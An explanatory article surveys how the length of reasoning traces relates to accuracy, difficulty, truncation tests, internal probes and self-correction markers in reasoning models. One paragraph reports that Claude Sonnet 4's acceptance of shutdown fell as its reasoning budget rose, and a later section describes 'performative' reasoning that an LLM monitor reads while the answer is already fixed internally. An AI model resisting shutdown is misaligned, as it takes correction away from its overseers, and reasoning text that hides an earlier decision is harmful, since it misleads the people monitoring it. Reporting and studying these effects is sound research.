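The simplest task mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The prompt puts irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code between the description and the question. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with long reasoning when the distractions were mathematical. With five such distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the natural setup fell from 70 percent for its shortest traces to 30 percent for its longest. In the traces, models repeatedly return to the irrelevant numbers and try to use them.

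OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted these distractions, but a familiar presentation could mislead it. When a trivial question looked like a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, models sometimes applied the puzzle's complicated solution. Adding distractions helped o3 in the controlled setup, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours are the best predictor. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on them and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Worked examples in the prompt largely corrected the problem. On logic puzzles with many clues to track, the longest traces often showed the model testing one hypothesis after another and questioning sound deductions.

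Longer reasoning also changed some of the models' answers about themselves. In a safety test of whether models mind being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning budget rose. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72 to 76 percent, and barely changed for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

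These results show that more reasoning can lower accuracy, but not that it usually does. Gema and colleagues designed or selected the tasks to expose the problem, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may not fail on the same tasks.

The natural and controlled results also differed. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length more consistently in the natural setup. DeepSeek-R1's steep fall on the counting task did not appear when Gema and colleagues set the amount of thinking. But Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell more in the controlled setup when the distraction was computer code.

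### Imposed budgets

Shorter traces can be more accurate in natural samples even if imposing a budget that shortens traces lowers accuracy. Suppose a model finds a good method quickly on some attempts, writes a short trace and is right 80 percent of the time. On other attempts it finds no good method, writes a long trace and is right 40 percent of the time. Forcing the model to stop early on one of these longer attempts would not give it the good method, and might remove its remaining chance of finding one. This is because length in natural samples may be a result of how well the attempt is going, while a budget changes the length regardless.

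*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested imposed budgets from 0 to 24,000 thinking tokens. If a model stopped short of its budget, software inserted the word "Wait" to keep it going. The table shows single-trace accuracy on AIME 2024, in percent.

| Budget in thinking tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
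| 0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 6,000 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| 10,000 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 20,000 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| 24,000 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

Thinking helped every model, and most of the gain came early. The two Qwen models' scores then rose slowly and unevenly, while the DeepSeek model's score peaked at 10,000 tokens and then declined. On a test this small, a 10-point drop is only three problems and could be chance. The effect of the low budgets is also unclear, because the paper defines a budget as a maximum in one place and as a guaranteed minimum in another. If the software also cut traces off at the budget, the low scores at 2,000 tokens partly reflect unfinished reasoning.

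Dividing the tokens among several shorter attempts and then combining them into one answer sometimes worked better than producing one long trace. With 24,000 tokens in total, Qwen3-8B scored 80.0 percent with the shorter attempts, compared with 66.7 percent for the long trace. Qwen3-4B improved from 60 to 70 percent, and the DeepSeek model stayed at 40 percent.

Turning thinking on seems to bring the largest benefit, but only on hard questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on separate sets of easy and hard questions. Some of the models can run with thinking on or off, which allows a direct comparison.

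| Model | Easy questions: accuracy off → on (%) | Thinking tokens per easy question | Hard questions: accuracy off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 → 93.8 | 1,519 | 6.9 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 → 98.1 | 1,588 | 14.0 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9 → 98.3 | 1,632 | 18.9 → 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 → 99.3 | 706 | 32.1 → 58.3 |

The easy questions include converting one meter to centimeters, and the Qwen models wrote about 1,500 thinking tokens on a typical easy question. The contrast between the easy and hard sets comes partly from how the questions were chosen. Another model had answered most of the easy questions correctly in all eight attempts, which leaves little room for improvement. For the hard set, Aggarwal and colleagues kept only task types on which a small thinking model had beaten a large non-thinking one by more than 10 percentage points.

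Their score for the easy set penalizes unnecessary thinking. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer with T thinking tokens scores

1 − T / 1,000,

or 0 if T is 1,000 or more. A correct answer after 250 thinking tokens therefore scores 0.75. Qwen3-8B scored 16.3 out of 100 with thinking on, although 98.1 percent of its answers were correct. The score measures economy and accuracy together, so a low value does not by itself mean poor reasoning.

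Length was also a poor guide to which model was better. On the hard set, Magistral-Small used 16,788 tokens per question and got 42.9 percent right, while GPT-OSS-120B used 4,968 and got 57.9 percent right.

Researchers who impose a budget should check that it changes trace length. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort and found that traces on arithmetic were about equally long at all three settings. When trace length doesn't change, an unchanged score is not evidence about the value of longer reasoning.

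Training can also change length, but it changes other things too. He et al. rewarded models for correct answers and penalized them for long traces. Traces became shorter at first, and accuracy rose on many questions that the original model had solved between a quarter and half of the time. Later in training, one model's traces grew again, mainly because its wrong responses got longer. When they rewarded length instead, the extra text came increasingly from repetition.

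A more precise intervention can test whether another measure merely tracks trace length. *U-Space* lengthens the reasoning without adding useful information and keeps the question and answer fixed, so any consistent change in an uncertainty score must come from the inserted text. The paper points out that matching traces of similar length is a weaker test, because matched traces may still differ in other ways.

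### Length as a sign of difficulty

If trace length mainly reflects difficulty, models should write more on the questions that people find hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested this with 120 people and 160 short puzzles. Each puzzle gives the beginning and end of a story and two possible explanations of what happened in between, and the task is to pick the more plausible one. Arthur compared the average time people took on each puzzle with the number of tokens in each model's trace, after adjusting both for puzzle length.

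The correlation was positive for all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. The strongest correlation explains about 30 percent of the remaining variation in people's response times, and the weakest about 5 percent. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B on each puzzle raised its correlation from 0.41 to about 0.55. Averaging is appropriate because difficulty is a property of the puzzle, and the length of a single trace is a noisy sign of it.

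Earlier work found a similar pattern on other tasks. Hu and Wang report that a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.57 between DeepSeek-R1's trace lengths and human response times within a task, and 0.97 between the averages for seven tasks. The second figure resembles a correlation computed from binned data, since it comes from only seven averages. Critics replied that matching lengths do not show that models and people reason alike, and that a model may simply have learned to write more on certain kinds of question. Those objections matter less to an evaluator, because a learned habit of writing more on harder questions would confound a pooled comparison just as much.

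Length is an imperfect sign of difficulty, too. According to Iacobacci and colleagues, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* found that models often misjudge how hard a problem is and write too little on the hard ones.

Still, trace length appears to track difficulty better than it tracks the quality of reasoning. It correlated positively with human response times for every model Arthur tested. On a fixed question, however, longer traces are sometimes less accurate than shorter ones and sometimes about as accurate, and sometimes accuracy peaks at a middle length. A model whose trace lengths follow human response times closely is not necessarily more accurate, either. In Arthur's study, GPT-OSS-120B had the strongest correlation but the lowest accuracy, 82.5 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, 89.4 percent, and a correlation of only 0.33. The accuracy gap is small for 160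 puzzles, but it doesn't suggest that a stronger correlation goes with higher accuracy.

Difficulty also affects whether extra thinking helps. When Arthur raised GPT-OSS-20B from low to high effort, its accuracy rose from 53.8 to 69.2 percent on the third of the puzzles that people found hardest, but did not reliably improve on the easiest third. A hard question may therefore require a long trace. If a model's average trace length rises from one test set to another, the most likely explanation is that the second set's questions are harder.

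## Thinking that continues after the answer is settled

A long trace can mean that the model took a long time to find its answer, or that it kept writing after finding it. Neither total length nor the thinking ratio can distinguish these cases. Several measures are meant to distinguish them by splitting the trace where the answer appears and reporting the share of text before or after that point.

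### Where to split the trace

An evaluator can choose from at least three points:

- The first correct answer is the earliest point at which the model has the right answer. Locating it requires an answer key.
- The first final answer is the earliest point at which the model has the answer it will eventually give, right or wrong. Locating it requires the complete trace but no key.
- The settling point is where the answer changes for the last time. It requires no key either.

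One way to find these points is to look for the answer in the text, but a model may be able to give an answer before writing it down. A truncation test looks for this earlier point:

1. Let the model write its full trace and final answer, and divide the trace into steps.
2. Keep only the first step, insert the end marker, and make the model answer immediately.
3. Record this forced answer, then repeat with the first two steps, the first three, and so on.
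4. Find the cut at which the forced answer is first right, first matches the final answer, or stops changing.

Suppose a model writes two traces for the earlier counting question, whose correct answer is 33. Each has ten equally long steps.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers after steps 1 to 10 | 41, 41, 33, 41, 41, 41, 33, 33, 33, 33 | 41, 33, 33, 41, 41, 41, 41, 41, 41, 41 |
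| First correct answer | Step 3 | Step 2 |
| First final answer | Step 3 | Step 1 |
| Settling point | Step 7 | Step 4 |

Trace A ends with the right answer, so its first correct answer and first final answer are at the same step. The model's answer changed for a while after step 3, so 70 percent of the trace follows the first final answer but only 30 percent follows the settling point. In trace B, the model had the right answer at step 2 and then switched to a wrong one. Measured from the first final answer, 90 percent of trace B is surplus, even though that part includes the only steps at which the model would have answered correctly.

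### Ratios based on the first correct answer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, introduced the ratio of the first correct step, which is the number of the step where the correct answer first appears divided by the total number of steps. If the answer first appears in step 12 of 20, the ratio is 0.6. They start a new step at every line break and average the ratio over correct responses only.

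On MATH-500, the ratio was below 1 in more than half of the responses from each of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, the model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. But a single closing line that repeats the answer is enough to bring the ratio below 1, so the number of such responses is a poor measure of how much text was unnecessary.

*THINK-Bench* uses tokens instead of steps. If F is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer and T is the number of thinking tokens, then

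efficiency = average of F / T across all questions,

where F is 0 if the correct answer never appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet locates the first correct answer in each trace.

The name is misleading because the score measures the fraction of the trace that comes before the model finds the answer, not how quickly the model finds it. A model that finds the answer after 9,900 of 10,000 tokens scores 0.99, while one that finds it after 100 of 200 scores 0.50.

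The zeros also make the score depend on accuracy. Dividing efficiency by accuracy roughly estimates the average efficiency on the questions a model solved. The last column shows this estimate for five of the 11 models that Li and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Efficiency | Accuracy | Efficiency divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 37.1 | 62.9 | 59 |
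| R1-Distill-7B | 49.5 | 68.5 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.1 | 94.9 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0 | 88.8 | 55 |
| Grok-3-mini-beta | 61.7 | 91.9 | 67 |

R1-Distill-1.5B has the lowest efficiency of all 11 models, mainly because it gets so many questions wrong. When it does find the answer, it seems to continue thinking for a smaller share of its trace than DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B.

DeepSeek-R1's efficiency rose from 0.46 on simple questions to 0.52 on difficult ones, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 0.42 to 0.50. Both models presumably made more errors on the difficult questions, which would lower their efficiency. The rise therefore suggests that the text after the answer takes up a smaller share of the trace on difficult questions.

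### What truncation tests find

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, ran truncation tests on five open models and five mathematics and science benchmarks. Depending on the model, 41 to 52 percent of thinking tokens came after the first point at which the model, if cut off, gave its final answer. The share after the settling point is probably smaller, because these tokens include text in which a model left its answer and later returned to it, as in trace A. They also include text after lucky matches, which are fairly likely on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA-Diamond.

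*How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports higher figures for a measure called step redundancy. If a trace has N steps and the forced answer is first correct after step k, then

step redundancy = 1 − k / N.

In the paper, four models each wrote three traces for each of 150 MATH-500 problems and 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The analysis covers the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended with the right answer. In a second version of the test, GPT-4o-mini read the same truncated traces and gave the forced answers. The table shows average step redundancy in percent.

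| Model | GSM8K, model's own answers | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini's answers | MATH-500, model's own answers | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 58.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 31.0 |

When the models gave their own forced answers, redundancy exceeded 60 percent in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of them, the median trace needed only its first step. These figures are probably higher than those of Min and colleagues because the questions were easier and wrong traces did not count.

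Redundancy fell as problems got harder. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH-500, it dropped from 73.1 to 46.1 percent for R1-Distill-7B and from 94.7 to 84.7 percent for QwQ-32B. The average number of steps needed rose from 1–5 on the easiest problems to 16–32 on the hardest. Individual traces varied even more. On a question about the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps when the first was enough. On a base-conversion problem, it wrote 45 steps, and the forced answer was right only after the last one.

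Even when a trace needs only its first step, that step may not contain the solution. The paper never tested the models with the whole trace removed, so they may have been able to answer many of these questions without any reasoning. A model may also finish its reasoning after the inserted end marker, as Koh and colleagues found in other shortened traces.

GPT-4o-mini's answers also suggest that the early text often did not contain the solution. When GPT-4o-mini answered instead of Qwen3, the redundancy of Qwen3's MATH-500 traces fell from 90.9 to 31.0 percent. The paper suggests that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from text in its own style. Alternatively, Qwen3 may be better at mathematics and need less help from the trace.

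The paper also reports that deleting a single step changed the answer for only 0.9 percent of the MATH-500 steps and 4.1 percent of the GSM8K steps. This doesn't mean that nearly all the steps could be deleted together. If a trace states an essential result twice, either statement can be deleted, but not both. Later steps also tend to repeat the answer. For QwQ-32B, the last 5 percent of a trace was enough to recover the right answer every time, so deleting an earlier step would rarely change the answer.

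### Whether redundant text is useless

A truncation test counts a check that confirms an answer as redundant, because the answer doesn't change. Checking can still be useful, since nobody can tell beforehand which traces will need it. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90 percent of the time, and checking corrects half of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. Checking then changes nothing in 95 percent of traces, but it raises accuracy from 90 to 95 percent.

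*THINK-Bench* counts a reflective step as valid if it correctly identifies an earlier error or adds a new reason to believe an earlier conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 90.9 percent of DeepSeek-R1's reflective steps valid, although about half of DeepSeek-R1's thinking tokens came after its first correct answer. The two results show that text can be reasonable by one measure even when another measure counts it as surplus, but an LLM judge's opinion is weak evidence that a step helped.

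Min and colleagues tested more directly what would happen if software stopped a model as soon as its answer looked settled. They applied two stopping rules to finished traces. One stops when the model's confidence in its forced answer exceeds 95 percent, and the other when three forced answers in a row agree.

| Result, averaged across models (%) | Confidence rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
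| First stops at a wrong answer | 44 | 64 |
| Of those, traces that later reached the right answer | 42 | 55 |

Multiplying the two rows suggests that about 19 percent of stops under the confidence rule and 35 percent under the agreement rule would have turned a right final answer into a wrong one. These figures do not include the benefit of stops that would have kept a right answer the model later abandoned. The agreement rule probably does worse because a model can hold the same wrong answer for several steps before noticing the error.

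*How Much Thinking is Enough?* tested an even simpler rule on DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces, stopping when two consecutive steps end with the same number. The rule removed 68 percent of the words but lowered accuracy from 72.5 to 32.5 percent, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before the final calculation.

A more careful stopping rule can avoid some of this extra thinking. Min and colleagues built a system called PUMA that tests whether to stop only when a new step repeats the previous one. It then stops only if the forced answer is confident and stable. PUMA reduced tokens by 26.2 percent on average without lowering average accuracy. This reduction is well below the 41 to 52 percent that followed the first final answer, partly because PUMA has to stop the model without access to the rest of the trace.

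Internal signals may help with this decision. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear formula that predicts how much of the trace remains from a model's internal state at each step. The formula predicts how long the model will continue, not how long it needs to, so a habit of rechecking easy answers would raise the estimate. Even so, when the researchers used the estimate to make words such as "wait" less likely at apparently easy steps, R1-Distill-7B's average output on MATH-500 fell from 3,955 to 3,216 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.0 percent.

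### Why models keep going

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* gives a mathematical explanation for the extra text. In its simplified account, a problem requires K successful steps, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Training rewards the model for reaching K successes and does not penalize length. The paper concludes that no stopping rule with a finite average length can be optimal.

This conclusion assumes that the model can't tell which attempts succeeded, so stopping at any point leaves some chance of failure. A model that can tell could always earn the reward by stopping at the Kth success, which takes K / p attempts on average, or 10 when K = 5 and p = 0.5. In this account, the extra length comes from the combination of unpenalized tokens and uncertainty about whether the problem is solved.

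Huang and colleagues argue that models are better at recognizing when to stop than their usual output suggests. Their sampling method, SAGE, generates several possible next steps for each of several partial traces, then keeps the traces with the highest average token log-probability under the model. It finishes when one of the kept traces reaches the end marker.

They first tested a token-by-token version on 100 MATH-500 problems with R1-Distill-7B. It scored 92 percent with an average of 2,213 thinking tokens, compared with 84 percent and 3,126 tokens for ordinary sampling. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the test's 10,000-token limit, which would cut off more of the longer traces from ordinary sampling. In their main results, the same model scored 91.6 percent on the full set with ordinary sampling.

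Huang and colleagues' training results are stronger evidence that models can do without much of the text. They trained models partly on traces found with SAGE. Qwen3-8B's average response on MATH-500 fell from 5,640 to 3,015 tokens, while accuracy rose from 94.4 to 95.0 percent. On AIME 2025, average length fell from 18,342 to 10,052 tokens, and accuracy fell from 67.3 to 66.6 percent. The correct answer also tended to appear closer to the end of the trace in the trained models. But these results do not show that the checks were useless before training, because a model that has learned to reason differently may no longer need them.

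Huang and colleagues also cite evidence from response length. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, examined AIME 2025 questions that Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. On 72 percent of these questions, longer responses were more likely to be wrong. But this figure comes from one model and at most 30 questions. It is also based on whole responses, so the extra text in the wrong ones may have come before the model found any answer.

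### Accuracy and confidence along the trace

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tracked the answer through the whole trace instead of looking for a single point. They cut traces from five open models at every tenth of their length, including a cut that left no trace. The models then had to answer a multiple-choice question with a single token, so they could not reason further. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

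Accuracy generally rose along the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, the five models scored between 30.8 and 42.3 percent with no trace and between 49.0 and 73.1 percent with the full one. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40 percent of the trace. This seems to conflict with the finding that one step is often enough, but these questions were harder, and Ballon and colleagues included traces that ended with wrong answers. Some of the late gain may also come from the model writing down its conclusion, which would make a one-token answer easier.

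The content of the trace mattered more than its length. Compared with no trace, full traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and a trace from another question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points. Shuffling the tokens of the original trace reduced the gain to 0.3 to 10.8 points.

The models also gave a rising probability to the answer they would eventually choose, whether it was right or wrong. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA-Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. High confidence late in a trace is therefore a poor reason to trust a settled answer.

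Between the empty trace and the full one, 7 to 11 percent of answers on GPQA-Diamond and 4 to 5 percent on MMLU-Pro went from right to wrong. Some of the initial correct answers were presumably lucky guesses rather than sound answers that the reasoning spoiled.

Forcing an answer can also cause errors. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped over the last tenth of the trace because 27 percent of its traces contained a formatting command that pushed the forced answer toward option A. Without knowing this, an evaluator might have attributed the drop to overthinking.

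### Whether the answer is already fixed inside the model

A forced answer shows what a model would answer if interrupted, but the interruption may change the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the model's eventual answer from part of a trace. They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, an LLM judge that read the partial trace and reported which answer, if any, the model had indicated.

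If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model may be writing out deliberation after it has already decided. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They measured it as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. A value near 0 means the two rose at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
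|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Many questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test, mainly require recall. On these, the probes could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started near chance and rose gradually as the models reasoned. On this harder test, DeepSeek-R1's text reflected changes in its internal state as they happened, but GPT-OSS-120B's did so only partly.

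Whether reasoning is performative or necessary can depend on the model's size as well as the question. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe for the 671-billion-parameter model predicted MMLU-Redux answers well from the start, while the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model began near chance.

"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this text. A trace that carefully reviews the options before choosing one would count as performative if the model already leaned toward the right option, because the monitor could report that no answer had been indicated yet. A successful probe also shows only that the answer can be predicted from the model's internal activity, and the model may still be able to change it.

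The traces contain fewer changes of direction when the answer seems fixed. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that level. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but a rate almost half as high in the most confident traces does not support that. Reconsiderations tended to follow internal shifts in DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux but to precede them in GPT-OSS-120B, and the pattern depended on how many steps the analysis allowed between the two.

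Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of tokens and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 percent saved half of the tokens and also kept 97 percent. Most of the omitted text was unnecessary for reaching the right answer, but some of it mattered.

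Two of their examples show why it is hard to tell in advance whether more thinking will help. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90 percent. On a question about Python 3, the probe also reached 90 percent, but the answer followed the rules of Python 2. The model noticed the difference at step 38 and changed its answer, so stopping at 90 percent would have kept the mistake.

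## Self-rejection rate: counting markers, review and abandoned steps

The trace clearly shows DeepSeek-R1 rejecting its earlier reasoning when it replaced its Python 2 answer, but most cases are harder to identify. Researchers count at least five different kinds of event as self-rejection, so a single trace can have several self-rejection rates.

### Five events to count

- A reflection marker is a word or phrase, such as "wait" or "let me check", that often introduces a check or a change of mind.
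- A review passage is text in which the model checks, restates or undoes earlier material.
- An abandoned branch is a line of reasoning that the model starts and then leaves.
- A changed answer is a candidate answer that the model replaces with a different one.
- A change of strategy is a switch to another method for the same problem.

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 50 that are not multiples of 5, and writes this trace:

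1. I'll add them in groups, and the ones from 1 to 10 give 40.
2. The ones from 11 to 20 give 120.
3. This is slow, so instead I'll add all 50 numbers and subtract the multiples of 5.
4. All 50 numbers add up to 1,275.
5. The multiples of 5 add up to 225, so the answer is 1,050.
6. Wait, I left out 50 itself.
7. The multiples of 5 add up to 275, so the answer is 1,000.
8. Let me check the total: 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275.
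9. Wait, does "from 1 to 50" include 50?
10. Yes, so the answer is 1,000.

| Event | Steps | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 6, 9 | 2 per trace |
| Any marker, including "instead" and "let me check" | 3, 6, 8, 9 | 4 per trace |
| Review | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 40% of steps, 30% of characters |
| Abandoned branch | 1, 2 | 1 per trace, 20% of steps |
| Changed answer | 7 | 1 per trace |
| Change of strategy | 3 | 1 per trace |

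The model rejected its own work twice, dropping its method at step 3 and its answer at step 6. Counting "wait" also gives two, but only by coincidence, because the second "wait" introduces a check that changes nothing and the change of method has no "wait". The abandoned branch contains no mistake, and the model would have reached 1,000 if it had kept adding groups of ten.

Two judges could also score the same event differently. If one treats the wrong answer at step 5 as another failed attempt, the share of failed steps rises from 20 to 30 percent. Explicit rules can reduce these disagreements. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find explanations, has its LLM judge count admissions of error, restarts, changes of strategy and missed details as backtracks. Comparisons of two valid methods and contrast words without an admission of error do not count. Under these rules, the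 invented trace probably has two backtracks, at steps 3 and 6.

Researchers can also count changed answers in models that write no trace. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal states instead of words. It counts a change when one multiple-choice option leads for at least three internal steps and the final answer, a different option, later leads for at least three. One version of the model changed its answer on 32 percent of questions.

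### Counting reflection markers

Searching for markers takes the least effort of these methods. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* examined 6,023 responses from R1-Distill-1.5B and counted an average of 106 markers per response. "Wait" made up 37 percent of the markers. The paper's list of common markers also includes "but", "okay", "maybe" and "however", which often involve no rejection, so the model certainly did not reject its earlier reasoning 106 times per response.

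Even the number of "wait"s is uncertain. Thirty-seven percent of 106 is about 39, but the paper reports that the 100 responses with the most "wait"s contained 492 in total, or about five each. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the second count covers only part of the data.

Wrong responses contained twice as many markers as correct ones. But this comparison pools different questions, and longer responses tend to contain more markers, so question difficulty and response length could explain the difference even if the markers themselves do no harm.

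A yes-or-no measure has the same problem, because a longer response has more chances to contain a backtracking phrase, even if the model is no more likely to change its mind at any given point. *The Value Axis* (2026) classified an AIME response as backtracking if it contained any of about a dozen phrases, and 1,584 of 4,550 responses (35 percent) did. Of those, 83 percent were at least 2,000 tokens long, compared with 45 percent of the others.

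Dividing by length removes this effect but can reverse a comparison between models. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 400 rebus puzzles, which use pictures and the arrangement of text to represent a word or phrase, and counted possible "aha moments", such as reflective phrases, failed checks and new candidate answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had 69.3 of these per 10,000 characters and Kimi K3 had 5.6. But the recorded traces averaged 310 characters for Claude and 19,205 for Kimi, so Claude had about two per puzzle and Kimi about 11. Claude's short traces may also be summaries, in which case its rate would describe the summaries rather than its reasoning.

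Different models also signal reconsideration in different words. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which studies how models follow paths in images, uses a separate list for each model. The list for GPT-5.4 includes "revising" and "rechecking", and the one for Kimi-K3 includes "need verify". For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers search for bold headings containing words such as "revise" or "backtrack". A single list based on "wait" would miss many of these, but separate lists make it hard to tell whether two models differ in behavior or only in how well their lists detect reconsideration.

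How often a marker signals a real correction depends on which markers are searched for and what counts as a correction. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) searched mathematical reasoning for "wait", "mistake", "error", "recalculate" and similar terms. Of 100 matches checked by hand, 94 were genuine self-correction or recalculation. That figure includes recalculations that may have confirmed the earlier result. The check also covered only matches, so it doesn't show how many corrections the search missed.

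Guo and colleagues applied a stricter test. They counted a possible aha moment as substantive only if it revised something the model had already put forward, with an identifiable trigger and explicit evidence. The share that passed ranged from 15 percent for Kimi K2.6 to 67 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 110 traces with 62 revisions that people had confirmed as effective, identifying revisions by reflection phrases alone had an F1 score of 65.3 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for the full criteria. F1 falls when a method misses real events or flags false ones.

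Some researchers are cautious about what their counts show. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) calls its phrase list a surface measure because nobody has compared it with human labels. It uses the list to compare experimental conditions, not to count real revisions. "Wait" accounts for 87 percent of the matches in its main category, so the researchers also calculated every rate without that word.

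Markers are also not independent of one another. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports that inserting a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none made the model about 100 times as likely to produce another over the next 20 positions. A high count may therefore come from one hesitation that set off several more.

They also made the model less likely to use any of the markers on their list. Its accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed at any difficulty level, and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Most of the markers were apparently unnecessary for solving these problems. The model could still have checked its work in other words, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether checking itself is necessary.

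### Markers that introduce agreement

Removing markers may do little harm partly because many of them lead to agreement with earlier steps. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, define a self-affirmation reflection as a redundant step that affirms earlier content, often after the reasoning was already correct. Step 9 of the invented trace begins such a reflection. A marker count treats it as self-rejection even though the model keeps its answer.

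To find such reflections, the researchers generated solutions to 500 MATH problems with R1-Distill-1.5B and split them into steps at blank lines. An LLM judge decided whether each step was a reflection and, if so, whether it affirmed what came before. The judge was 80.6 percent accurate on 20 problems that the researchers had labeled. It had the most trouble with steps that repeated a conclusion without an explicit phrase such as "that's correct".

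A model can also affirm a mistake. In the paper's main illustration, a model counts the ways to arrange three different math books and five different English books on a shelf when each subject must stay together. In the part of the trace shown, a sentence beginning with "Wait" leads the model to 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, which it then declares correct. The right answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, because the two subjects can be placed in only two orders. The reflection was redundant in the sense that it changed nothing, but a better one could have caught the error.

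Liu and colleagues found that the first word of a self-affirmation reflection tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When they sampled other continuations at these points, the model sometimes went straight on with the solution. They therefore blocked "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened outputs by between 8.4 percent (Qwen3-32B) and 18.7 percent (R1-Distill-1.5B) without further training, and accuracy stayed nearly the same.

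The probabilities for the two types of reflection overlap, so this rule also blocks some useful reflections. Liu and colleagues argue that the model can still begin a necessary check with another word. If so, blocking "wait" could lower a model's marker count without changing how often it rejects its own reasoning.

### Review ratio and failed-step fraction

The most detailed test of self-rejection measures is *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues at Meta and New York University. It compares three features of a reasoning trace: its length, the share spent on review, and the share of steps on abandoned branches. The ten models tested are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models.

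The study used 300 HARP questions (50 at each of six difficulty levels) and all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Each model wrote 16 traces per question, which gave 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

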